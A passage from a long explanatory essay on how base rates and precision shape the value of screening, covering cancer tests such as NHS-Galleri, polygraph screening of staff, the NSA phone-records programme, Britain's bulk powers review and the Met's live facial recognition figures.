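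The denominator in these trials includes women who were invited but did not attend. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because people who accept an invitation to screening tend to be healthier in other ways. For women in their forties, the Canadian task force estimates that screening averts 0.27 deaths per 1,000 based on trials, and 0.79 to 0.94 based on observational studies, which compare women who attended with women who did not. It describes the trial estimate as a "real-world" situation and the observational estimate as a "best case scenario". Non-attendance alone would explain this gap only if about two-thirds of the invited women had not attended, so differences between the women, or between the studies, probably explain some of it.

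### When an alert is worth acting on

Deaths per 1,000 women invited help a health service decide whether to offer screening. A doctor deciding how to respond to a positive result needs to know the probability of cancer at which acting becomes better than waiting.

Let *p* be the precision of the alert, *B* the benefit of acting when the alert is right and *H* the harm of acting when it is wrong, each compared with doing nothing. Acting brings an average benefit of *pB* and an average harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when

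*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the rule is to act when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even precision*. It is 50% when acting on a true alert does as much good as acting on a false one does harm, and 10% when the good is nine times the harm.

Suppose that finding and treating a dangerous breast cancer has a benefit *B* of 50 units, and that the harm *H* is 1 unit for an unnecessary biopsy and 30 units for unnecessary surgery. The break-even precision, *H*/(*B* + *H*), is then 1/51, or about 2%, for a biopsy and 30/80, or 37.5%, for surgery. A recalled woman with a 25% chance of cancer should therefore have a biopsy, but a surgeon should not operate based on the mammogram alone. Ulvila and Gaffney's rule for network intrusions is the same formula with *B* set at 500 times *H*.

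Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this approach for medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they add the option of ordering another test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment.

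This also means an accurate test can be useless. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of a patient whose chance of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat any patient whose chance is above 50%, this patient gets the same treatment either way and might as well skip the test.

When some cancers are overdiagnosed, and treating a harmless cancer does as much damage as treating a healthy person, *p* should be the share of alerts on which acting helps, which is smaller than the share that are correct. Suppose half of a test's alerts are correct and the treatment has a break-even precision of 37.5%. Treating everyone flagged would be justified if none of the cancers were overdiagnosed. If 30% of them are, acting helps in only 35% of cases, so treating everyone flagged does more harm than good on average. A biopsy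 cannot solve this, because it shows whether a tumour is cancer, not whether that cancer would ever have caused trouble.

### A blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a blood test from the American company Grail, looks for DNA fragments that tumours shed into the blood. Software examines chemical marks on the DNA and reports whether there is a sign of cancer and in which organ. The test can detect more than 50 types of cancer, most of which have no screening programme.

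The largest test of it so far is NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial that recruited about 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77. Everyone gave blood three times, about a year apart, but the researchers tested samples from only half of them. The first full papers appeared in September 2026. Gibbs (2026) summarises them in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reporting that the test found about a third of cancers. EMJ's *Multi-Cancer Early Detection Screening Trial Results* reports that 52% of positive results were correct and that 99.55% of people without cancer tested negative, which makes the false positive rate 0.45%.

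Together these rates imply that about 150 of every 10,000 people tested had cancer. The test flagged about 50 of them and missed 100. It also flagged about 45 people who did not have cancer. About 52% of the people flagged had cancer, roughly twice the share among people recalled after a mammogram in England. One reason is that the test looks for dozens of cancers at once, which raises the base rate to about 1.5%. If a test for any one of the rarer cancers had the same false positive rate, most of its positive results would be wrong.

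The trial's main outcome was the number of people diagnosed at a late stage, after the cancer had grown or spread, and testing did not reduce it. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that stage 3 and 4 diagnoses of 12 selected cancers were 3% more common in the tested group, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% fewer to 14% more. The researchers had hoped for 20% fewer, which is well outside that range.

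Diagnoses at stage 4, the most advanced, did fall. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, told NHS-Galleri's own news page that the reduction was clinically meaningful, at more than 20%, and grew stronger by the third year. In *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, Levin-Scherz (2026) gives the published figure as 14% and notes that it was not statistically significant. If stage 4 diagnoses fell but stages 3 and 4 combined did not, stage 3 diagnoses must have risen. The test may have caught some cancers just before they spread, which might help those patients, but the change could also be due to chance.

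The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that screening of any kind found 1,173 cancers in the tested group, about four times the 290 it found in the untested group. Total diagnoses differed much less, at 3,637 and 3,400. So of the 883 extra cancers that screening found, about 646 would have been diagnosed during the trial anyway, from symptoms or emergencies. The other 237 are either overdiagnoses or cancers that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended. Longer follow-up should show which, because the untested group will catch up if those cancers would have surfaced later.

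An earlier study, PATHFINDER 2, had even better accuracy figures. Particle News reports that Galleri's precision was 61.6% and that adding it to standard screening found more than seven times as many cancers within a year. But the study had no randomised comparison group, so it could not show whether anyone benefited.

Even a clear success on the main question would not have shown that the test saves lives, because stage at diagnosis is only a proxy for the risk of death. The modelling study *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* calls the use of such a measure in a screening trial unprecedented, and says that the measure and the short three-year follow-up make the results hard to interpret. The argument for using stage is that it gives results sooner. A trial that counted deaths would take at least a decade, as the McGill Office for Science and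 Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* points out, and by then the technology might be obsolete.

American advisers and officials have drawn different conclusions from these results. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that a panel advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 7 to 2 in September 2026, with one abstention, that the test's potential benefits outweigh its risks. But the panel refused to call it a test for "early detection". The agency's chief reviewer stressed that it missed two cancers in three, and one consumer advocate feared that people with a negative result would put off seeing a doctor about symptoms. Precision is calculated only from positive results, so it would not include that harm.

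An editorial published with the trial, quoted by Levin-Scherz, gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. In October Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, also said the data do not support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026). Grail expects FDA approval in early 2027, MedTech Dive reports. The panel and the editorial do not flatly contradict each other, because a test can be worth allowing for people who want it before there is enough evidence to offer it to everyone.

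### Where the analogy with surveillance fails

Mammograms are voluntary, and the charity Breast Cancer UK, which supports the national programme, says the decision to have one should rest on a full understanding of the risks and benefits. A woman who thinks a number needed to screen of 2,000 is too high can decline. Someone whose bank or police force scans everyone usually can't, and may not know the scan took place. Consent doesn't make a poor screening programme good, but it does mean the people harmed by it have accepted that risk.

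The patient also stands to gain from the test. It has a small chance of saving her life and a larger chance of leading to a needless biopsy, and she can weigh one against the other by her own values. In most surveillance, the harm *H* falls on an innocent person who is flagged, while the benefit *B* goes to someone else, a possible victim. The break-even formula still gives an answer, but only if it is fair to offset one person's loss against another's gain. That is disputed, which is partly why proportionality includes a fair-balance step. Some monitoring is closer to medicine. For example, a bank that blocks a payment on a stolen card is often protecting the same customer it inconveniences.

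Tumours also don't try to evade detection as hackers do, so a detection rate measured in one group of patients will usually hold for similar patients a few years later, while a rate measured on hackers may not. Surveillance may also deter crimes, whereas a mammogram can't deter a tumour. Deterred crimes never appear in surveillance records, so confirmed cases can understate the benefit of surveillance as well as overstate it.

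Evasion and deterrence also make surveillance harder to study with a randomised trial. If police monitored a random half of a city's streets, offenders could move to the other half, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. If offenders didn't know which streets were monitored, they might behave better everywhere, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Missed cases are also harder to count in surveillance, because a fraud that nobody notices may never be recorded, whereas most dangerous cancers that a scan misses eventually cause symptoms and enter a cancer registry, which is how the English programme knows about its 3 in 1,000.

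## Polygraph tests and bulk telephone records

Spies and terrorists are much rarer than breast cancers, and the agencies that look for them publish few counts. Two American programmes, however, received thorough public reviews. The Department of Energy gave lie-detector tests to staff at its laboratories, and reviewers had to consider spies whom the tests might scare off. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and reviewers had to consider whether the programme's successes might have happened without it.

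### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to infer whether the person is lying. A 1988 law bars most private American employers from screening staff with polygraphs but exempts the government. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assesses the evidence and considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies.

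The example assumes a test with an *accuracy index* of 0.90. This is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The council thought real polygraph screening could not reach 0.90. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy involved a specific incident, usually a mock crime, whereas a screening examiner has to ask vaguer questions about a whole career.

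The agency can choose a "suspicious" threshold, which fails many people, or a "friendly" one, which fails few.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the suspicious threshold, the test detects 80% of the spies, but only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the friendly threshold, it classifies 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets. A test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly.

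No choice of threshold avoids this, because the scores of spies and loyal employees overlap. The council's model assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that the two curves have the same width. An accuracy index of 0.90 puts the average spy about 1.8 standard deviations above the average loyal employee, so many loyal employees still score higher than some spies. Lowering the threshold catches more spies but also fails more loyal employees, who outnumber spies 999 to 1. Moving from the friendly threshold to the suspicious one catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. Only a more accurate test, which would push the curves further apart, could reduce both kinds of error.

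Even a much more accurate test would help less than a higher base rate. The National Research Council uses a *false positive index*, the number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person who fails. In the notation used earlier, the index is *f*(1 − *b*)/(*bd*), and precision is 1/(1 + index). An appendix published by the National Academies gives the index for tests that detect half of the guilty.

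| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.90 | Accuracy index 0.80 | Accuracy index 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 545 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 23 | 54 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

Replacing a poor test with an excellent one cuts the false positive index about eightfold. Raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 cuts it about a thousandfold, because the number of innocent people per guilty person falls from 999 to 1. A detective and a security officer can therefore get very different results from the same test. If half of the detective's suspects are guilty, about 81% of those who fail a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 are guilty. If 1 in 1,000 of the security officer's colleagues is a spy, about 0.4% of those who fail the same test are spies.

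### What a pass or a fail is worth

The council worried even more about the people who pass. In the example, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test and still has a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing with the friendly threshold. Yet the council found that security officials widely believed someone who passes is "cleared".

Real programmes seemed to use friendly thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, 290 people (3%) showed significant responses or volunteered substantive information. The council judged that three such tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, before he had done considerable damage. At the example's 20% detection rate, three tests would catch a spy 49% of the time if their errors were independent, and probably less often in practice.

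The polygraph has no follow-up test comparable to a biopsy, so an agency must either investigate hundreds of loyal people or put their careers on hold. The CIA once had several hundred officers with unresolved results, and some were effectively suspended for years. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee screening. It advised that if agencies screened with it anyway, a fail should only trigger an investigation and never by itself decide what happens to someone's job.

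A commission on FBI security had proposed testing only the people who could do the most harm, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council pointed out that this reduces the number of false positives but not the risk to each person tested. The Energy Department later narrowed its testing in a similar way, from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. With the suspicious threshold in the example, the number of loyal people who failed would drop from about 3,200 to between 320 and 400, but each loyal person tested would still have a 16% chance of failing. Precision would improve only if spies were more common in the most sensitive jobs.

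### Spies who never try

The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening might be useful even if it caught nobody. It might deter employees from spying, discourage risky applicants and prompt people to confess. These effects depend on what people believe about the machine, and only indirectly on whether it works. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert box they believe is one.

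A count of alerts doesn't measure deterrence, which can lower precision, as it can with hackers. If fear of the test deterred five of the ten spies, precision at the friendly threshold would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, but the laboratories would have five fewer spies, more than the two the test would have caught among all ten.

It is very hard to find out whether the test deters spying. A researcher would have to compare the amount of spying in tested and untested workforces, and nobody knows how many undetected spies either contains. The council thought some deterrence likely but was struck by how little research there was on it. Good scientists may also refuse jobs or leave them rather than risk a false accusation, a harm that no count of alerts includes. If the people who run the test share the belief that makes it a deterrent, they may relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

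Deterrence is a reasonable argument for a screening programme, but it needs its own evidence. A deterrent effect is also no reason to distrust a particular employee who fails the test, because even a machine that measured nothing could deter spies if they believed it worked.

### Three hundred searches

The NSA's phone-records programme relied on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That section let the government ask a court that meets in secret for records relevant to an FBI investigation. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden to reveal that the court had interpreted this to cover the phone records of people under no suspicion. The main public assessment is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). The board is an independent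 federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures, and its members had access to classified material.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the court's orders required certain phone companies to give the NSA virtually all their call records every day. Each record gave the two phone numbers and the call's date, time and length, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. There is no official public figure for how many it held. In 2014 officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency was getting less than 30% of American call data, because people were switching from landlines to mobile phones.

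The programme doesn't fit the funnel well, because the NSA did not check every record for signs of terrorism. An analyst started with a "seed", a phone number that the agency had reason to associate with terrorism, and looked up the numbers that had been in contact with it. The analyst could then look up the contacts of those numbers and, until the rules changed, go one step further. If every number had 100 contacts, one seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third.

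In 2012, analysts started their searches from around 300 phone numbers, known as seeds. A defender of the programme could say that the NSA searched for only 300 numbers in a year. A critic could reply that, if each number had 100 contacts, two steps from the seeds would reach up to three million numbers, or that the agency held the records of everyone who used those phone companies. All three statements would be fair, but none measures how many terrorists the searches found.

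### Would it have happened anyway?

Officials preferred to talk about successes. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that two surveillance programmes had contributed to understanding or disrupting 54 terrorist plots and related events. One programme collected phone records in bulk, and the other, under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collects the messages and calls of selected foreigners abroad. Officials linked the phone records to only 12 of the 54, but people often repeated the claim as 54 attacks stopped by collecting phone records.

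"Contributed to" is also a weak test, since a phone record that confirmed what the FBI already knew would pass it. A stricter test is a programme's *counterfactual contribution*, the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. Stopping a plot counts only if the plot would otherwise have gone ahead. We can't observe what would have happened without the programme, so any estimate has to use probabilities. If a programme contributed to 12 successes, and each had a 95% chance of happening anyway, the programme added 0.6 of a success on average. Overdiagnosis raises the same problem in medicine.

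The oversight board applied something close to this stricter test. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It also knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack.

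That suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the phone-records programme had broken the law, but it upheld the conviction because the programme had not tainted the evidence. The judges had read the classified file, and they added that official statements suggesting otherwise did not match the file.

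According to the board, the programme was useful mainly for giving investigators extra leads about suspects they already knew and for helping to show that some foreign plots had no American connection. The extra leads largely duplicated what the FBI was finding by itself. The FBI could get records about particular suspects without anyone collecting everybody else's, which matters for the necessity step of proportionality. A White House review group similarly concluded that investigators could readily have obtained the useful information in time with conventional orders.

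Judging a programme by its counterfactual contribution can undervalue it as a backup. If two programmes would each have found the same suspect, closing one would make no difference, but closing both would let the suspect escape. An agency can reasonably pay for some duplication if one of its sources might fail, but this is harder to justify when the duplicate is a database of the whole country's calls.

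Two of the board's five members filed separate statements. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme should not have to prove its worth by having already stopped an attack. The statistics give her argument some support. If decisive cases turned up at random about once every 2.3 years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in seven years. The record therefore makes frequent successes very unlikely but does not rule out rare ones. Whether a rare success would be worth the intrusion depends on how bad the attack would have been and how likely ordinary methods were to stop it.

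The board did see value in some surveillance. Later in 2014 it found that surveillance under section 702 had helped uncover previously unknown plots, and that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on information collected that way.

### Britain's bulk powers

British evidence is much more favourable to bulk collection. In 2016, while Parliament was debating a bill that would give the intelligence agencies powers to acquire data in bulk, the government asked David Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the practical case for those powers. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) assessed four: intercepting communications, acquiring records of them from phone and internet companies, hacking devices on a large scale, and holding large sets of personal data. Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group, notes that he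 submitted his findings two months after the government published his terms of reference.

The agencies supplied about 60 case studies. Anderson's security-cleared team checked cases against intelligence reports from the time, questioned some 85 officials and asked whether less intrusive methods could have achieved the same results. Anderson put the burden of proof on the agencies. He also asked for internal documents about how useful the powers were, including any that weakened the agencies' case, and received some that described failures.

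Because most operations draw on many sources, he asked whether a power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it, not whether it had been the sole cause of a success. He concluded that there was a proven operational case for three of the powers and a distinct but unproven one for bulk hacking, which the agencies had not yet used. He thought that in the great majority of the case studies, other methods could not have matched the bulk powers' contribution.

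Some of the cases are strong evidence even by the stricter test. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, bulk interception located the hostages within 72 hours and then revealed an immediate threat to their lives, and soldiers rescued them. Anderson judged it highly likely that at least one hostage would otherwise have died before a rescue could be attempted. After terrorist attacks in France, the agencies used bulk interception to sort through about 1,600 leads, which would have taken much longer with individual warrants. Speed alone can be a counterfactual contribution, because a slower method may identify the same plotter only after the attack.

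But the agencies chose the cases, and most of them were successes. Sixty good examples can show that a power sometimes works, but not how often it fails or how many innocent people it leads investigators to examine. Anderson recognised that a few success stories were not enough, so he asked for the internal documents. These helped, but they contained no failure rate because nobody had calculated one. The agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception achieved its aim, and Anderson had the impression that they considered its value obvious.

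The published percentages don't fill this gap. Just under half of the intelligence reports from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, used data from bulk interception, and about 5% used records that phone and internet companies had supplied in bulk. Like the share of FBI cases linked to a bank report, these figures show how often a source appears in finished work, but not how much of the work would have been impossible without it. GCHQ made a stronger claim about cyber-attacks, saying that 95% of those the agencies detected against Britain in the first half of 2016 came to light only through bulk interception. That claim does address what would have been missed without bulk interception, but its denominator leaves out attacks that the agencies missed or that only private firms noticed.

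Liberty had argued to Anderson that targeted surveillance would have been enough in some of the government's published examples. He disagreed, citing details that the group had not been allowed to see. His team's access makes his judgement worth more than an outsider's guess, but outsiders cannot check it without the same access. William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, objected that bulk collection gives analysts so much data that they miss attacks. Anderson found no sign of this at GCHQ, which filters out much of the material before analysts see it, although he agreed that they work better with less to look through.

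Anderson did not dispute the American finding on section 215. He argued that it could not simply be applied to Britain, even though Britain also used one of its powers to put communications records from several companies into a single database. British analysts could use more kinds of data for more purposes, and they used the data far more. In 2015 MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to examine these records, compared with the NSA's total of about 300 seeds in 2012. Applications and seeds are not quite the same unit, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference.

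The two reviews also differed in what they accepted as a benefit. In one British case, investigators used the records to quickly identify the person behind a threat as a known hoaxer, and Anderson counted this as useful because it freed them for other work. The American board acknowledged a similar benefit from phone records showing that a foreign plot had no American connection, but it questioned whether the public should accept the routine collection of its phone records for help with cases that posed no threat to the country. Some of the disagreement about bulk data is therefore about which successes to count, and more case studies would not settle it.

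Anderson also did not decide whether the powers were proportionate. The government had left that question to Parliament, and he warned that approving every intrusive power that works would lead to a police state.

### The law now

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency could obtain those connected to particular numbers. James Comey, then FBI director, said the new system "should work as well or better", which fits the board's view that the old program had added little. The NSA stopped using the new system in 2019, and its legal basis expired in March 2020. American investigators can still get the phone records of particular people. A 1981 presidential order still allows the intelligence agencies to collect communications in bulk outside the country.

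Britain kept all four powers in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister must approve each bulk warrant, and a judicial commissioner must then review it. This is a stronger check than the one in the earlier interception regime, which the European Court of Human Rights found inadequate in 2021. A 2024 amendment loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

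## Live facial recognition in London

Unlike the intelligence agencies David Anderson reviewed, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, counts its wrong alerts. It publishes the number for every place where it scans the faces of passers-by. Supporters and opponents of live facial recognition therefore tend to quote the same figures but disagree about which ones matter.

### From a face to a police stop

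In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how the system works. Cameras film people in a public place. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a *watchlist*, a list of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score for a comparison is high enough, the system raises an alert. Officers then look at the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. If a face doesn't match anyone on the list, the software deletes its numbers immediately.

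A scan is one face checked against the whole watchlist. The base rate is the share of passing faces that belong to people on the list, so the police partly control it by choosing whom to list and where to put the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a register with one row per deployment, shows how much the location matters. On 17 July, cameras in Brixton detected about 28,600 faces and raised 25 alerts, all correct. On 6 August, cameras near Leicester Square detected about 28,200 faces and raised one alert. The threshold was the same on both days, and each watchlist had a little over 18,000 entries.

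That threshold was 0.64, the Met's usual setting. The score only measures how alike two pictures are. The chance that an alert is right also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. British Transport Police uses the same number and calls it a "confidence threshold", which could wrongly suggest that an alert has a 64% chance of being right.

A longer watchlist also creates more chances of a false match. The Met's register for 6 January to 16 October 2026 lists a total of 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 17 confirmed false alerts. With about 18,000 entries on a typical watchlist, that is roughly one false alert for every five billion comparisons. The error rate needs to be that low because the software compares each passing face with all 18,000 entries.

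### The Met's figures for 2024–25

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* summarises the force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. In 203 deployments, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Police made 962 arrests.

The Met prefers to divide its 10 false alerts by the 3,147,436 faces scanned, which gives 0.0003%, or one false alert for every 315,000 faces. Dividing by the 2,077 alerts instead gives 0.48%, or one in 208. The second rate is about 1,500 times the first but still very low, so critics can't say that most of the Met's alerts are wrong. The Met scanned about 3,270 faces for each arrest.

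The railway force has mixed up the two denominators. It says in its FAQ that, in the Met's experience, about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions" is incorrect. That figure makes sense only as a share of faces scanned, but most readers would take a recognition to be a match. They would then think the system is about a thousand times more reliable than it is.

The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) instead questioned the value of correct alerts, objecting that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's totals are consistent with that, since 1,115 of the 2,077 alerts (54%) did not lead to an arrest. The watchlist includes people who are free but subject to court-imposed conditions, and officers stop some of them to check that they are complying. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, for example, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach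 of their conditions.

The system's precision is 99.5% if a confirmed threat means a person who is on the list, and 46% if it means a person whom the police then arrest. The first figure is the better test of the software, while the second is more relevant to whether the stops are justified. However, judging the stops by arrests alone undervalues checks that encourage people to keep to their conditions.

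Officers stopped six of the ten people who triggered false alerts and let the other four walk on. The Met says that it spoke to each of the six for less than five minutes and that a false alert has never led to an arrest. On these figures, each scan of someone who is not on the watchlist has about a 1 in 525,000 chance of leading to a mistaken stop.

The 3.1 million faces belong to fewer than 3.1 million people, since some people passed the cameras more than once. The Met doesn't know how many fewer, because it deletes the data it would need to recognise a face it had already scanned.

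The published figures include neither the detection rate nor the number of arrests that would have happened anyway. In some cases ordinary policing had clearly failed. One man arrested at the carnival had been wanted since 2015, and a woman arrested in Croydon, in south London, had been at large for more than 20 years. Police might soon have found others at home. A fair estimate would require knowing how long each person had been wanted and what police had already done to find them.

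The 2026 register gives similar rates. It lists 2,878 alerts, of which 17 (0.6%) were confirmed as false, and 1,496 arrests, or one for every 3,100 faces. It also lists about 50 alerts that the force counts as true but has not confirmed. If all of those were wrong, the false share would be 2.3%, which is still low but about four times the share based on confirmed errors.

### Half a million faces at railway stations

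In February 2026 British Transport Police began its own pilot at London railway stations. Up to June, the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One error in 330,000 faces is 0.0003%, almost exactly the Met's rate, but 100% of the pilot's alerts were false.

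Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by the end of July, the pilot's cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones.

A pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon is a useful comparison because it was about the same size. The Metropolitan Police reports the results in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

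| | Met, all deployments, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, Oct 2025–March 2026 | Railway stations, Feb–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | over 470,000 | over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0003% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| False share of alerts | 0.48% | at most about 0.6% | 100% |
| Arrests from alerts | 962 | 173 | 0 |
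| Faces per arrest | 3,270 | 2,700 | no arrests |

The Croydon share assumes that each arrest followed a separate correct alert. The Croydon and station pilots scanned similar numbers of faces and made one mistake each, but police in Croydon arrested 173 people and police at the stations arrested nobody as a result of a match.

The base rate is the most likely explanation. In 2024–25 the Met's cameras raised one correct alert for about every 1,520 faces. If people on the watchlist had passed the station cameras as often, half a million faces would have produced about 330 correct alerts. If the Met's error rate per face stayed the same but only one face in a million produced a correct alert, precision would fall from 99.5% to 24%. At one in ten million it would fall to 3%, even though the software could be just as good in all three cases.

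Few listed people passed the cameras because the railway force limited its list to serious offences and to people of interest to itself, and used only custody photographs that it held. Transport for London, which runs the Underground, gives robbery, knife crime and sexual assault as examples of serious offences. Someone wanted by the Met for burglary could therefore walk past the station cameras without raising an alert.

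People wanted by the police do use the stations. On 15 April, the Met's cameras outside King's Cross scanned 26,343 faces and raised eight alerts, which led to seven arrests. Near London Bridge on 1 July, they scanned 27,957 faces and raised eight alerts, none confirmed as false. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that railway officers at the pilot's own deployments arrested four people wanted by other forces, without help from the cameras.

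The force told Jaffer that it had set "a deliberately high threshold" to make misidentification less likely, but the Met also uses 0.64, so the threshold can't explain the difference. Data from Manchester suggest that the length of the list matters instead. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) includes five deployments in the city centre in late 2025. Two used lists of about 2,900 people and produced seven alerts from some 33,000 faces. The other three used lists of about 9,000 people and produced 40 alerts from 97,000 faces. The rate of alerts was roughly twice as high with lists about three times as long, although the numbers are small and the days differed in other ways.

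The system may also have a low detection rate. Station concourses are crowded and may be badly lit, and some custody photographs may be old. A lack of correct alerts could mean either that no listed people walked past or that the cameras missed them all. The force could test the detection rate cheaply by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk through the station at busy times.

The single false alert shows very little about accuracy at the stations. If the stations had the Met's precision, the chance of a lone alert being wrong would be 1 in 208, so precision there is probably lower. But with only one alert, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 0% to 97.5%. The error rate per face is also uncertain, with an interval from about one in 20 million to one in 90,000. The evidence that the two forces have the same error rate is therefore no stronger than the evidence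 that all the railway force's alerts are wrong.

The absence of correct alerts is much stronger evidence. If correct alerts occur at random, seeing none in 500,000 faces means their true rate is probably below one in 167,000, less than a hundredth of the Met's rate. Whatever the cause, the pilot as the force ran it was a poor way to find the people on its list.

The British Transport Police pilot cost £320,786 for 18 deployments, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026). Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, pointed out that a shop can count facial recognition as a success if known shoplifters stay away, whereas police who use it to catch people succeed only if they catch some. British Transport Police reports less crime during its operations but attributes this to the extra officers and wider policing. The Met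 reports that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during its own pilot, compared with the same months a year earlier. It gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so the effect of the cameras is unclear there too.

In August the railway force extended its trial to November and expanded it to Underground stations. Scanning more faces will help the force measure the false positive rate, but if it keeps the same watchlist, the extra scans may do little to show whether the system can catch anyone.

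### What changed after 2020

In one deployment in early 2020, the Met's cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. In that deployment, 87.5% of alerts were false, compared with 0.48% in 2024–25.

In 2020 there was one correct alert for every seven false ones, and there are now about 207 correct alerts for every false one. Most of this improvement came from fewer false alerts, which fell from one in 1,230 faces to one in 315,000, a factor of about 256. Correct alerts rose from one in 8,600 faces to one in 1,520, a factor of nearly six. A higher base rate could not have caused the fall in false alerts.

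A longer watchlist could not have caused the fall in false alerts either, because adding names gives each passer-by more chances of a false match. The fall must have come mainly from a better algorithm, a stricter threshold or clearer pictures. A stricter threshold alone would also have reduced the number of correct alerts, but those became more common. The Met may have combined a stricter threshold with better software, or with a list of people more likely to be nearby.

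The rise in correct alerts is less certain because the 2020 figure is based on a single correct alert. At the 2024–25 rate, 8,600 faces would produce between five and six correct alerts on average, and the chance of getting at most one would be about 2%. So the rate probably rose, perhaps because the Met put more people on its lists or chose its locations better. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the old and new software on the same footage with the same list.

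A single deployment can also mislead by chance. On 3 August 2026 the Met's cameras in Cricklewood, north-west London, raised six alerts, of which one, or 17%, was false. The register gives the false alert rate for that day as 0.028%, because it divides by the 3,500 faces seen. Neither figure is good evidence of how the system performs in general. The 2020 result is harder to dismiss as chance, because at the 2024–25 error rate, seven false alerts in 8,600 faces would essentially never happen.

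### Errors by ethnicity

BBC News reports in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

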